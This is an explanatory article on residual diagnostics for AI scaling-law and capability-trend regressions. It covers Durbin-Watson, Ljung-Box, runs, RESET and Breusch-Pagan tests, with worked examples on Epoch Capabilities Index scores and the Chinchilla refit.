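# Residual tests for AI scaling-law and trend fits, and whether forecasts should depend on them

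## What is being fitted, and what does a residual tell us?

To forecast AI progress, researchers often fit a curve to measurements of past models and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. A residual is the difference between a measurement and the curve's value at the same point. The curve has probably captured the regularities in the data if the residuals show no pattern, but has left something out if they do. Statisticians have a family of tests for detecting such patterns. How much those tests matter for a forecast depends partly on the choice of curve and the source of the data.

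### Three regressions that look alike

A scaling law relates a language model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next piece of text, to the resources that went into training it. One laboratory trains a ladder of models, picks the size and the amount of training text for each, and keeps the rest of the recipe as constant as it can. The most common formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

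L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, explains the three terms as separate sources of error. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited data and compute; the second term comes from having too few parameters and the third from having too little data. The fit estimates five numbers: E, A, B, α and β. If α were 0.35, doubling the number of parameters would cut the second term by about 22% and leave the other two unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that such a law describes one experimental family, in which architecture, data mixture, optimiser, tokeniser and evaluation stay comparable.

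A trend in training compute has a simpler formula and messier data. The analyst regresses the logarithm of each model's compute on its release date,

log C = a + b·t + error,

with one point for each model and models from many developers. The slope b is the growth rate, and log 2 divided by b is the doubling time. Some analysts put loss in the place of compute. Either way, nobody planned the points. They are whichever models companies chose to release, minus those whose compute no outsider could estimate.

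The third regression predicts a capability score from a model's release date. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Another is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates each time horizon with a separate fitted model, so the score already contains estimation error before anyone fits a trend to it.

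All three look like points along a line on a chart, but a laboratory that doubts its scaling law can train another model at any N and D it can afford, or repeat an old run with a new random seed. A trend over release dates can't be checked this way, because no one can repeat a past year. Release date is also only a proxy for money, hardware and better methods. If spending stalled next year, the trend in compute would change, but the scaling laws would not.

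### Why some of these curves are straight in logarithms

If compute grows exponentially, C = C₀·e^(gt), then log C = log C₀ + g·t, which is a straight line against time. A pure power law, L = A·C^(−α), is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic: log L = log A − α·log C.

With an irreducible loss E, the power law is no longer a straight line on log-log axes, because the logarithm of L = E + A·C^(−α) does not split into a sum. The slope is −α·(L − E)/L, which is close to −α when the loss is far above E and shrinks towards zero as the loss approaches E. The curve therefore flattens even though the law has not changed. Subtracting E first restores the line, since log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, but that requires knowing E, and Zhao warns that a wrong value distorts the exponent.

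In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a term for the irreducible loss. Leaving the term out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

The same bend can appear in trends over time. If compute grows exponentially and loss follows a power law in compute, then loss decays exponentially towards E over time, and a chart of log loss against release date also curves. An analyst might report a slowdown in AI progress because of that curve, even though compute was still growing at the same rate and the scaling law had not changed.

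### Errors and residuals

A regression model describes each observation as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true curve and ε is the error, which is whatever pushed the observation off that curve, such as the random initial weights or a badly chosen learning rate. *What terminology do statisticians use to describe process models?*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that neither the true parameters nor the errors can be known outside simulations. An analyst can compute the residual, which is the observation minus the value from the *fitted* curve.

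Residuals only approximate the errors. Fitting moves the curve towards the points, so the residuals are smaller on average than the errors. It also makes the residuals depend on one another, so in a straight-line fit with an intercept they always sum to zero. A line fitted to two points passes through both, leaving no residuals however large the errors are. NIST notes that residual plots become hard to interpret when the number of parameters is close to the number of observations, which is a concern for scaling laws with five parameters. Among the papers that reported their sample size, Li and colleagues found anything from four points to several hundred, and most papers used fewer than 50.

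If the model is right and there are enough points, the residuals should look like the errors. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which proposes a refined scaling law, applies this standard to one part of its fit. If that part is accurate, what remains should behave like white noise, with no pattern in either N or D. A pattern is evidence of mis-specification, though it rarely identifies the cause. Zhao lists three possible causes of systematic residuals in a scaling law: a change of regime that the formula omits, an effect of the data mixture, or an artefact of optimisation. The shape of the pattern is sometimes a good hint. In part of the data behind *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), the residuals of the standard formula curved visibly against model size, which prompted an extra term in the law. With that term included, the residuals were about as large as variation between repeated runs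 alone would produce.

The units of a residual also matter, since a gap of 0.05 is 1.25% of a loss of 4 but 2.5% of a loss of 2. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) therefore minimises squared differences of log loss, which penalises relative error and gives all scales equal weight. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), the usual choice today is to apply the Huber loss to log residuals. The Huber loss grows as the square for small gaps and only linearly for larger ones. The common threshold is 0.001 in log loss, so any point more than about 0.1% off the curve falls in the linear part, and outliers affect the fit much less than they would under least squares.

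### What least squares assumes

Least squares finds the parameters that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Anyone can run the calculation on any data, but interpreting its output requires assumptions, which fail in different ways.

If the formula has the wrong form, the fitted curve is wrong, and more data of the same sort will not fix it. The uncertainty estimates are also wrong, because the calculation counts misfit as noise. *Testing for Lack of Fit*, a chapter of biostatistics notes from Johns Hopkins, shows that when a straight line is fitted to data from a quadratic, the estimated error variance is far too large. Prediction intervals therefore tend to be wider than necessary within the range of the data, and beyond that range they can be in the wrong place altogether.

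*The errors are unrelated to the regressors.* Suppose that a laboratory tunes its large models more carefully than its small ones. The fitted effect of size will then include gains that came from tuning, and the exponent will be too steep. Mistakes in recording a regressor also break this assumption, and in a straight-line fit with random recording errors they usually flatten the slope. The curve can still predict well while larger models keep getting more careful tuning, but it fails when that stops. Residuals do little to reveal the bias because the fit absorbs it into the coefficient. NIST's *Case Study --- Pontius Data* points out that the raw residuals of a least-squares fit are orthogonal to the regressors by construction, so a line fitted to a plot of one against the other always has slope zero.

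The textbook standard errors assume that *the errors are independent of one another*. But two models from the same developer may both be above the trend because they share data, code and staff. Serial correlation, where each error is correlated with the ones before it, usually leaves the fitted curve right on average but makes the standard errors wrong, typically too small. For a long, evenly spaced series in which each error correlates at 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the true variance of the slope is about three times what the textbook formula gives. In that case, 20 models carry roughly as much information as seven independent ones. Serial correlation also makes the forecast worse than it could be, because when the latest model is above the line, the next one is more likely to be above it too, and plain least squares doesn't use that information.

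*The errors have equal variance.* Heteroscedasticity, the failure of this assumption, also leaves the curve right on average, but the fit wastes information by giving noisy points the same weight as precise ones, and the usual standard errors are unreliable. The prediction interval is probably affected most because, according to NIST's *The random errors have a constant standard deviation*, most methods use one estimate of random variability for every prediction. The interval for the next large training run will therefore be too wide if small runs scatter more than large ones, and too narrow if they scatter less.

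*The errors follow a normal distribution.* Fitting the curve does not require this assumption, and neither do the standard errors in a large sample. Exact intervals from a small sample do require it. So does the standard prediction interval at any sample size, because it has to cover a single new error, which is not averaged over many points. For a scaling law, even normal errors would not give exact intervals, because the exponents enter the formula nonlinearly and the usual calculation is therefore an approximation.

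### Inside the data and beyond it

An estimate within the observed range of the regressors is an interpolation, and one outside it is an extrapolation. A formula of slightly the wrong form is often harmless for interpolation, because data on both sides constrain the curve. Almost all forecasts of AI progress are extrapolations to larger models or later dates, where the estimate depends mostly on the form of the curve.

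In an invented example without noise, a laboratory trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The true law is L = 1.5 + 2.5·C^(−0.1), where L is loss and C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. An analyst forgets the irreducible loss of 1.5 and fits a straight line to log loss against log compute. The first five rows of the table show the data, and the last two show forecasts.

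| Compute (smallest run = 1) | True loss | Straight-line fit | True loss relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 3.948 | +1% |
| 10 | 3.486 | 3.509 | −1% |
| 100 | 3.077 | 3.118 | −1% |
| 1,000 | 2.753 | 2.771 | −1% |
| 10,000 | 2.495 | 2.463 | +1% |
| 100 million | 1.896 | 1.536 | +23% |
| 10 billion | 1.750 | 1.213 | +44% |

R², the share of the variation in the response that the fit accounts for, is 0.996 here, yet the fitted exponent is 0.051 when the true one is 0.1. At 10 billion, the line predicts a loss below 1.5, which no amount of compute can reach. The line also underestimates the compute needed for a loss of 1.9 by a factor of about 60. At 100 million, the standard 95% prediction interval runs from about 1.39 to 1.70 and misses the true value of 1.896. The interval widens with distance from the data, but it allows only for noise and uncertainty about the line's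 slope, not for the possibility that the true relationship is not a line.

The residuals were positive, then negative three times, then positive, and that pattern was a warning about the fit. R² doesn't reflect the pattern because squaring the residuals removes their signs and summing the squares removes their order. R² also rises when the data span more orders of magnitude, because the total variation grows and a misfit of 1% becomes a tiny share of it.

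The same can happen with real measurements. The NIST case study uses 40 calibration readings from a load cell, a device that converts weight into a measurable deflection. A straight line gives an R² that the software rounds to 100.0%, and the fit looks perfect on a scatter plot. But the residuals form a clear arch, and a formal lack-of-fit test overwhelmingly rejects the line. Adding a quadratic term cuts the average absolute residual from 0.00183 to 0.00016. Calibration specialists consider that improvement important, though the straight line would have been good enough for someone who needed only a rough reading.

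Good residuals do not guarantee a good forecast either. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed two scaling laws whose fitting losses were both within 1% of the best achievable. At 300 times the training range, the two differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied for a given loss. They also refitted four published ladders of real models with roughly the standard procedure, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. The alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a target loss, though part of that spread reflects imperfect optimisation by the standard procedure. How far beyond its data a scaling law can be trusted is still an open question. Li and colleagues found no consensus on it, and only 13 of the 51 papers they reviewed had trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

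## Which tests find structure in residuals, and how do they work?

A residual test measures one kind of pattern as a single number and compares it with the values that patternless errors would produce. The null hypothesis is that there is no pattern. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. A test's power is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a pattern of a given strength exists. When power is low, failing to reject provides almost no evidence that such a pattern is absent.

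The Durbin-Watson, Breusch-Godfrey, Ljung-Box and runs tests detect serial correlation. Ramsey's RESET detects curvature, and the Breusch-Pagan and White tests detect heteroscedasticity. These categories overlap in practice. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data leaves long stretches of residuals with the same sign, which look like serial correlation.

### Durbin-Watson

The analyst puts the observations in order, fits the curve by least squares, and computes

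d = Σ(e_t − e_{t−1})² / Σe_t²

where e_t is the residual of observation t. The sum on top runs from the second observation to the last, and the sum below covers all of them. If neighbouring residuals resemble each other, their differences are small and so is d. The statistic lies between 0 and 4. The null hypothesis is that the errors are serially uncorrelated, and the alternative is that each error equals ρ times the one before plus fresh noise.

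Expanding the square gives

d = 2(1 − r) − (e_1² + e_n²)/Σe_t²

where r = Σe_t·e_{t−1}/Σe_t² is the correlation between neighbouring residuals. In a long series the last term is negligible, which gives the textbook approximation d ≈ 2(1 − ρ) and explains why a value near 2 means no serial correlation. In a short series with a large residual at either end, the approximation can be badly off.

The exact critical value depends on the regressors' values, so no single table can list it. Durbin and Watson instead derived lower and upper bounds that hold for any regressors. White and Savin (1977), in *The Durbin-Watson Test for Serial Correlation with Extreme Sample Sizes*, extended the tables of these bounds to samples of 6 to 200 observations and up to 20 regressors. According to *Durbin-Watson Significance Tables*, an appendix that reprints these tables, the test for positive correlation rejects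 the null hypothesis if d is below the lower bound, does not reject it if d is above the upper bound, and is inconclusive in between. In the appendix's example, a classic regression of spirits consumption with 69 observations and two regressors, d is 0.249, far below the 1% lower bound of 1.377.

The Durbin-Watson test is often inconclusive for small samples. For a line fitted to 10 points, the inconclusive zone at the 5% level runs from 0.88 to 1.32, while for 100 points it runs only from 1.65 to 1.69. The appendix suggests not rejecting the null hypothesis inside the zone, but *Time Series Regression VI*, a MATLAB tutorial from MathWorks, reports a rule of thumb among econometricians to suspect positive correlation whenever d is below about 1.5, whatever the sample size. *The Distribution of the Durbin-Watson Test Statistic* describes a one-tailed test that avoids the inconclusive zone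 by replacing the two bounds with a single critical value, which software can compute for the regressors at hand.

The statistic compares only neighbouring residuals, so it could miss a pattern that repeats every fourth model. The test is also invalid if the regressors include earlier values of the response, as in a regression of each model's score on its predecessor's. MathWorks warns that it is very sensitive to other kinds of mis-specification, so a low d doesn't establish that the errors themselves are correlated.

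### Breusch-Godfrey and Ljung-Box

The Breusch-Godfrey test can check several lags at once. Its null hypothesis is that each error is uncorrelated with the p errors before it. The analyst fits the original regression, then regresses its residuals on the original regressors and the previous p residuals, using zeros where the first observations have no earlier residuals. If the null hypothesis is true, the number of observations times the R² of this second regression approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. For p = 1, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if this value is above 3.84.

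The test is valid even when one of the original regressors is an earlier value of the response, because the second regression keeps those regressors. A scaling law is nonlinear in its exponents, so the second regression instead uses the derivatives of the fitted formula with respect to each parameter. The Chinchilla formula has five parameters, so a test with two lags estimates seven coefficients, and a ladder of ten models provides little data for estimating them. The chi-squared distribution is also only a large-sample approximation.

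Ljung-Box works directly on the correlations between residuals. If r_k is the correlation between residuals k places apart, its statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k²/(n − k)

summed over lags 1 to h. The null hypothesis is that all h correlations are zero, and Q is then roughly chi-squared with h degrees of freedom. Squaring means that positive and negative correlations count alike.

MathWorks explains that a small h misses correlation at longer lags, while a large h dilutes a real correlation with many uncorrelated lags. It adds that the chi-squared distribution can be unreliable in small samples, and that the usual correction for the number of estimated coefficients was derived for a different class of models. Neither test distinguishes a missing variable from errors that persist on their own.

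### The runs test

The runs test has the null hypothesis that the signs of the residuals come in random order. A run is an unbroken stretch of residuals with the same sign. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative residuals, and n in total, the expected number of runs is 2n₁n₂/n + 1. Far fewer runs suggest positive serial correlation or a curve in the residuals, and far more suggest that the residuals alternate in sign. For small samples, the exact p-value comes from counting the possible arrangements of the signs.

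The runs test ignores the size of residuals, so one wild residual cannot dominate the count, although it can still tilt the fitted line and so change the signs of the others. Ignoring size also discards information. In the previous section's invented ladder of five models, where the analyst forgot the irreducible loss, the residual signs were plus, minus, minus, minus, plus. Two pluses and three minuses can be ordered in ten ways, and five of those have three runs or fewer. The p-value is therefore 0.5, even though the fit later missed the true loss by 44%.

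The fit also makes regression residuals depend on one another, which slightly violates the test's assumption. This matters when there are only a handful of points.

### What order should the points be in?

All four serial-correlation tests need the residuals in a sequence. For a trend across model generations, that sequence is the order of release. For a scaling law there are at least three possible sequences, because the analyst can sort the runs by model size N, data D or compute. The tests detect a pattern only if the chosen order puts the residuals that share it close together.

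Suppose a laboratory trains nine models, one for each combination of three sizes and three amounts of data, and the formula misfits only the effect of model size. The residuals, in arbitrary units, are +1 for the small models, −2 for the medium ones and +1 for the large ones. Sorted by size and then by data, they are +1, +1, +1, −2, −2, −2, +1, +1, +1, and the Durbin–Watson statistic d is 1.0. Sorted by data and then by size, they are +1, −2, +1, +1, −2, +1, +1, −2, +1, and d is 3.0. The same residuals therefore suggest positive correlation in one order and negative correlation in the other, though both values are inconclusive with two regressors and nine points. Sorting by compute mixes the two dimensions and may produce ties, in which case the analyst must choose the order of the tied models.

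Release dates are unevenly spaced, and "lag 1" means the previous model on the list, not a fixed time ago. In the ECI series analysed below, consecutive models are 22 to 352 days apart. If the correlation between errors halved every 50 days, it would be about 0.74 for two models 22 days apart and below 0.01 for two models 352 days apart, yet every test above treats both pairs as the same lag. An estimate of r therefore averages over very different gaps. Ordering by date can also hide differences between developers. If one company's models are always above the line and another's always below, releases that alternate between them look like negative serial correlation, while sorting by company would show a block of positive residuals and a block of negative ones.

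### Ramsey's RESET

RESET, short for regression equation specification error test, needs no order. Its null hypothesis is that the fitted formula has the right shape, so that powers of its own fitted values add nothing. The analyst fits the model, computes the fitted values, then refits with their squares, and perhaps their cubes, as extra regressors. The statistic is

F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/q] / [SSE₁/(n − p − q)]

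where SSE₀ and SSE₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after the addition, p is the number of coefficients in the original model and q the number of added powers. For a straight line in date, adding the squared fitted value is the same as adding date squared, so the test reduces to asking whether a parabola fits significantly better than a line.

RESET detects the misfit in the invented five-model ladder, which the runs test missed. The squared term absorbs more than 99% of the squared residuals, and the test rejects the original fit by a wide margin. The example had no noise, which makes RESET look better than it would on noisy data, but it outperformed the runs test mostly because the misfit was a smooth bend, the kind of misfit RESET tests for.

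The test has less power against a sudden jump or a wave with several turns, because one or two powers of the fitted values approximate those shapes poorly. With two regressors, it detects curvature only along the fitted values, so an upward bend in N and a downward bend in D can partly cancel. It cannot detect a missing variable that is unrelated to the fitted values. An F statistic above the threshold doesn't mean that a parabola is the right replacement, since many shapes resemble one over a short range.

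### Breusch-Pagan and White

Tests for unequal variance use the squared residual as a rough estimate of the error variance at each point. The Breusch-Pagan test's null hypothesis is that the variance does not change with the regressors. The analyst fits the model, squares the residuals and regresses the squares on the original regressors. In the usual version now, the statistic is the number of observations times the R² of that second regression. Under the null hypothesis, it is approximately chi-squared, with as many degrees of freedom as there are regressors, not counting the constant.

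This test catches variance that rises or falls steadily, for example if small training runs scatter more than large ones. It misses variance that peaks in the middle of the range. White's test also catches that case, because it adds the squares and cross-products of the regressors to the second regression. Two regressors, such as log N and log D, become five terms, and four regressors become fourteen, which is too many to estimate from a dozen models.

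Both tests can mislead when the curve fits badly. Large systematic errors in the formula and large random scatter both produce large squared residuals, and the second regression can't separate the two. It therefore makes sense to check the curve's shape first.

How much a rejection matters depends on what the fit is used for. MathWorks cites simulation evidence that heteroscedasticity usually distorts the standard errors of coefficients only a little, and less than serial correlation does in most economic data. That makes heteroscedasticity somewhat less worrying when the fit is used to estimate a growth rate, but not when it is used to compute a prediction interval.

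### Ten to thirty models is not many

The Durbin-Watson bounds show how strong a pattern must be to be detected. For a straight line and a 5% test, d must be below 0.88 with 10 models, 1.13 with 17, 1.35 with 30 and 1.65 with 100 for a clear rejection. Ignoring the end term, these values correspond to correlations between neighbouring residuals of about 0.56, 0.43, 0.32 and 0.17. The true correlation between the errors probably has to be higher, because a line fitted to few points tilts to follow slow swings in the errors and removes part of them from the residuals. The runs test also needs a strong pattern. With five positive and five negative residuals, it rejects only if they form two or three runs.

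Large samples have the opposite problem, because the test can reject a model over tiny correlations. Estima's *Diagnostics in Large Samples*, part of the documentation for an econometrics program, gives an example with 2,500 observations and a simplified Ljung-Box test with 25 lags. If the typical residual correlation is just 0.03, the statistic is about 56 and the p-value is 0.0003, though probably no change to the model would remove correlations that small. A scaling-law fit that uses every logged point from a few training runs could easily have this problem. Estima suggests repeating the test on each half of the data. Correlations that appear at lags 7 and 17 in one half and at different lags in the other are not a systematic failure, but large ones at lags 1 and 2 deserve attention.

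Running many tests also creates false alarms. In MathWorks' example, a regression of credit defaults on 21 observations passes the Durbin-Watson test, the runs test, and both Ljung-Box and a test for variance that changes over time, the last two at three settings each. It then fails a test of normality with a p-value of 0.0484. Nine independent tests of a good model would produce at least one rejection at the 5% level 37% of the time. These nine tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide, but a single p-value just under 5% among so many tests is weak evidence of a problem.

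### A worked example: record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has published the score of each model that set a new record on its index, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. There are 17 such models up to April 2026, counting only the higher scorer where two share a release date. Including only record-setters also affects the errors, as a later section explains. The table gives the residuals from a straight-line fit of score against release date, first with all 17 models and then without GPT-4.

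| Date | Model | ECI | Residual, all 17 | Residual, without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | +8.6 | (+13.9, not in the fit) |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | −4.3 | −1.9 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
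| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
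| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | +2.3 | +0.6 |

With all 17 points, the squared differences between neighbouring residuals sum to 174.1 and the squared residuals sum to 151.2, so their ratio, d, is 1.15. Without GPT-4, the sums are 31.7 and 32.1, and d is 0.99. The results of the other tests, each at the 5% level, are below.

| | All 17 models | Without GPT-4 |
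|---|---|---|
| Slope, points per year | 13.4 | 15.7 |
| Durbin-Watson d | 1.15: inconclusive (bounds 1.13 and 1.38) | 0.99: rejects (bounds 1.11 and 1.37) |
| Breusch-Godfrey, one lag (threshold 3.84) | 0.5: does not reject | 4.1: rejects |
| Ljung-Box, one lag (threshold 3.84) | 0.5: does not reject | 4.8: rejects |
| Runs test | 7 runs, p = 0.18: does not reject | 4 runs, p = 0.01: rejects |
| RESET, squared term (thresholds 4.60 and 4.67) | F = 10.5: rejects, curve bends upwards | F = 5.5: rejects, curve bends downwards |
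| Breusch-Pagan (threshold 3.84) | 9.8: rejects | 0.7: does not reject |

Including GPT-4, one of the 17 models, changes almost every row of the table. It has this much influence because it came out long before the rest. Epoch AI counts 352 days until Claude 3 Opus overtook it, compared with a median lead of about seven weeks for later models. A point so far to one side pulls the fitted line towards itself. GPT-4 raises the left end, which flattens the slope by 2.3 points a year and puts the five models from February to September 2024 below the line.

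Although GPT-4 pulls the fitted line towards itself, its residual still accounts for 49% of the sum of squared residuals. The drop from its residual to the next one makes up 80% of the sum of squared differences used to calculate d. This one large difference hides the similarity between the other neighbouring residuals. The correlation r is 0.16 with GPT-4 and 0.50 without it.

The two Durbin-Watson results are more similar than they look, however. The test has an inconclusive zone only because its tables have to cover every possible set of regressors. Approximating the distribution of d from its mean and variance for these dates gives p-values of roughly 0.015 with GPT-4 and 0.005 without it, so a test with a computed critical value would probably reject the null hypothesis in both cases.

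A lag-1 residual autocorrelation (r) of 0.16 would by itself put the Durbin-Watson statistic (d) at 1.67. The end term lowers d by another 0.52. It is this large because GPT-4 comes first in the series and has the largest residual. The Breusch-Godfrey and Ljung-Box tests have no such term, and neither detects serial correlation in the full series.

RESET rejects the straight line with or without GPT-4, but the best parabola bends upwards with it, as if progress were accelerating throughout, and downwards without it. The F statistic alone shows that a line fits badly, but not which way the data curve. The Breusch-Pagan test finds evidence that the scatter changes over time only when GPT-4 is included.

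Reporting the fits with and without GPT-4 is more informative than choosing one. The line through the other 16 models, extended back to March 2023, passes through 111.9. That is well below the interval for GPT-4's score in Epoch's table, 121.4 to 133.4, so noise in the score does not explain the gap. There is also no independent reason to think that GPT-4 doesn't belong in the series. Epoch starts the series there because data on earlier models are sparse, so there are no earlier scores to show whether GPT-4 was exceptional or the end of a flatter stretch. Epoch also refits the index as new benchmarks and models arrive, which shifts past scores slightly, so the second decimal of any of these statistics means little.

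Without GPT-4, the residual signs come in four runs: four minuses, six pluses, five minuses and one plus. A weakness of the Ljung-Box test is that its result can depend on the number of lags. Here it rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation with one lag, where the statistic is 4.8, but not with three lags, where the statistic is 5.5 and the threshold is 7.81.

Those runs have more than one possible explanation. The errors may be persistent, for instance because successive record-holders often come from the same company and share methods. In that case, the straight line is the right shape and only its standard errors are wrong. Alternatively, the trend may curve. Adding a squared term to the 16-model fit raises d from 0.99 to 1.33, so a parabola accounts for part of the pattern. It may not account for all of it, because 1.33 lies between the bounds for two regressors (0.98 and 1.54), where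 the test is inconclusive.

The remaining candidate is a change at one point in time. The record rose by 12.7 points in the 180 days between June and December 2024, about 1.6 times the pace of the line fitted without GPT-4. The residuals turn positive with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a later edition of the scores, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models, d is 1.90, above the upper bound of 1.34. For the 10 non-reasoning models, where GPT-4 is again the distant point at the start, d is 1.19, which is inconclusive because it lies between the bounds of 0.88 and 1.32.

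This modestly favours a change in late 2024 over errors that persist throughout. With thirteen points, a test can detect only a residual correlation of about 0.5 or more, and Epoch chose the dividing date after its earlier report had found an acceleration there. Break tests check whether such a change is more than a lucky choice of date by accounting for the search across possible dates.

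## What have residuals revealed in fits of loss to model size and data?

Researchers who fit scaling laws seem mostly not to use the tests described above. They plot the residuals, look for a pattern and, if they find one, change the formula. That is not always the right response, because in the best-known case of bad residuals the error was in the published numbers rather than the formula.

### Bad residuals from a sound formula

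For its Chinchilla study, DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β to their losses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data from a chart that shows each model as a dot, whose position gives the model's size and training compute and whose colour gives its loss. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

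This yielded 245 runs. The team left out five, in which large models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The published formula's residuals on the remaining 240 runs were not centred on zero.

The table compares three sets of parameters. The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under each set, so higher is better. The last column gives the number of tokens per model parameter that minimises the loss predicted by each formula at Chinchilla's compute budget, assuming compute equals 6ND.

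| Parameters | E | A | α | B | β | Log-likelihood, 240 runs | Log-likelihood, 245 runs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 562 | 532 | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 838 | 714 | 59 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 880 | 758 | 18 |

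Rounding accounts for 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the published parameters and the refit on the 240 runs. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. At D = 10¹¹ tokens, rounding β raises the data term 410.7/D^β by 13%, from 0.302 to 0.342. Rounding α and E lowers the predicted loss, but by less. For a model with a billion parameters and 10¹¹ training tokens, the published formula gives a loss of 2.386 and the unrounded one gives 2.355. This 1.3% difference is 13 times the residual at which the Huber loss starts to down-weight a point as an outlier.

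Shifting the residuals in one direction lowers the Durbin-Watson statistic regardless of the order of the training runs, so that test might well have detected the problem. The runs test could have missed it because it checks only the order of positive and negative residuals, not how many there are of each. Neither test could have shown whether the cause was a rounding error or a wrong formula.

### The error that hardly showed

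With the unrounded parameters, the residuals look nearly the same on a plot as those from the refit, but the log-likelihood is still 42 units lower. Besiroglu and colleagues ran a likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice that gap with a chi-squared distribution, here with five degrees of freedom, and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. This formal test compares two sets of parameter values for the same formula and does not look for a pattern in the residuals.

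One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The DeepMind team had mistakenly minimised the average Huber loss over the runs instead of the sum. This made the objective hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum.

The plot didn't reveal the error because residuals depend only on the sum of the three terms. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the unrounded fitted parameters predict a loss of 2.531 and the refit predicts 2.530. The refit's data term is lower by 0.12, but its irreducible loss is higher by about the same amount. These differences no longer cancel at larger scales. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded parameters predict 1.921 and the refit predicts 1.974.

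The split between the terms also determines how a laboratory should divide its compute between model size and data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepMind's estimates imply about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit implies about 20. (The table has 59 and 18 because the ratio depends somewhat on the compute budget.) Two other methods in the Chinchilla study had already given about 20, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla at that ratio. So the disagreement between the study's own methods was the better warning.

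DeepMind's confidence intervals were also suspiciously narrow. It put the exponent that relates the best model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Epoch AI's interval is about 50 times as wide, and Epoch estimates that an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had estimated the uncertainty by refitting resampled data, but those refits stopped early too, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values.

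Including the five excluded runs raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and B from about 2,100 to about 12,500 (with a standard error of about 62,000), but the recommended ratio only rises to 25.6. These are also the only runs that the refitted formula seems to describe badly. All five combine a large model with very little data, a combination that has caused problems for the Chinchilla formula elsewhere too.

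### Curvature in model size

In other cases, the pattern led researchers to a new formula. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* studies language models for cheap, unreliable chips. The researchers imitated such chips by setting blocks of four numbers in the models' matrix products to zero, each block with probability p, in both training and use. They trained 16 model sizes, from 8 million to 930 million parameters, at 17 values of p between 0 and 0.2. The ten smaller sizes had four data budgets each, and the six larger ones had only the shorter budgets. With two random seeds for each combination, this makes roughly 100 runs for each p.

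The Chinchilla formula worked when p was zero, and the curved residuals appeared at higher values of p. The researchers judged the residuals from a plot that averages over data budgets and seeds. Repeated seeds give a direct estimate of the noise, so they could have run a formal lack-of-fit test, but the paper doesn't report one.

Their new formula replaces the size term A/N^α with

exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = log(N/40 million).

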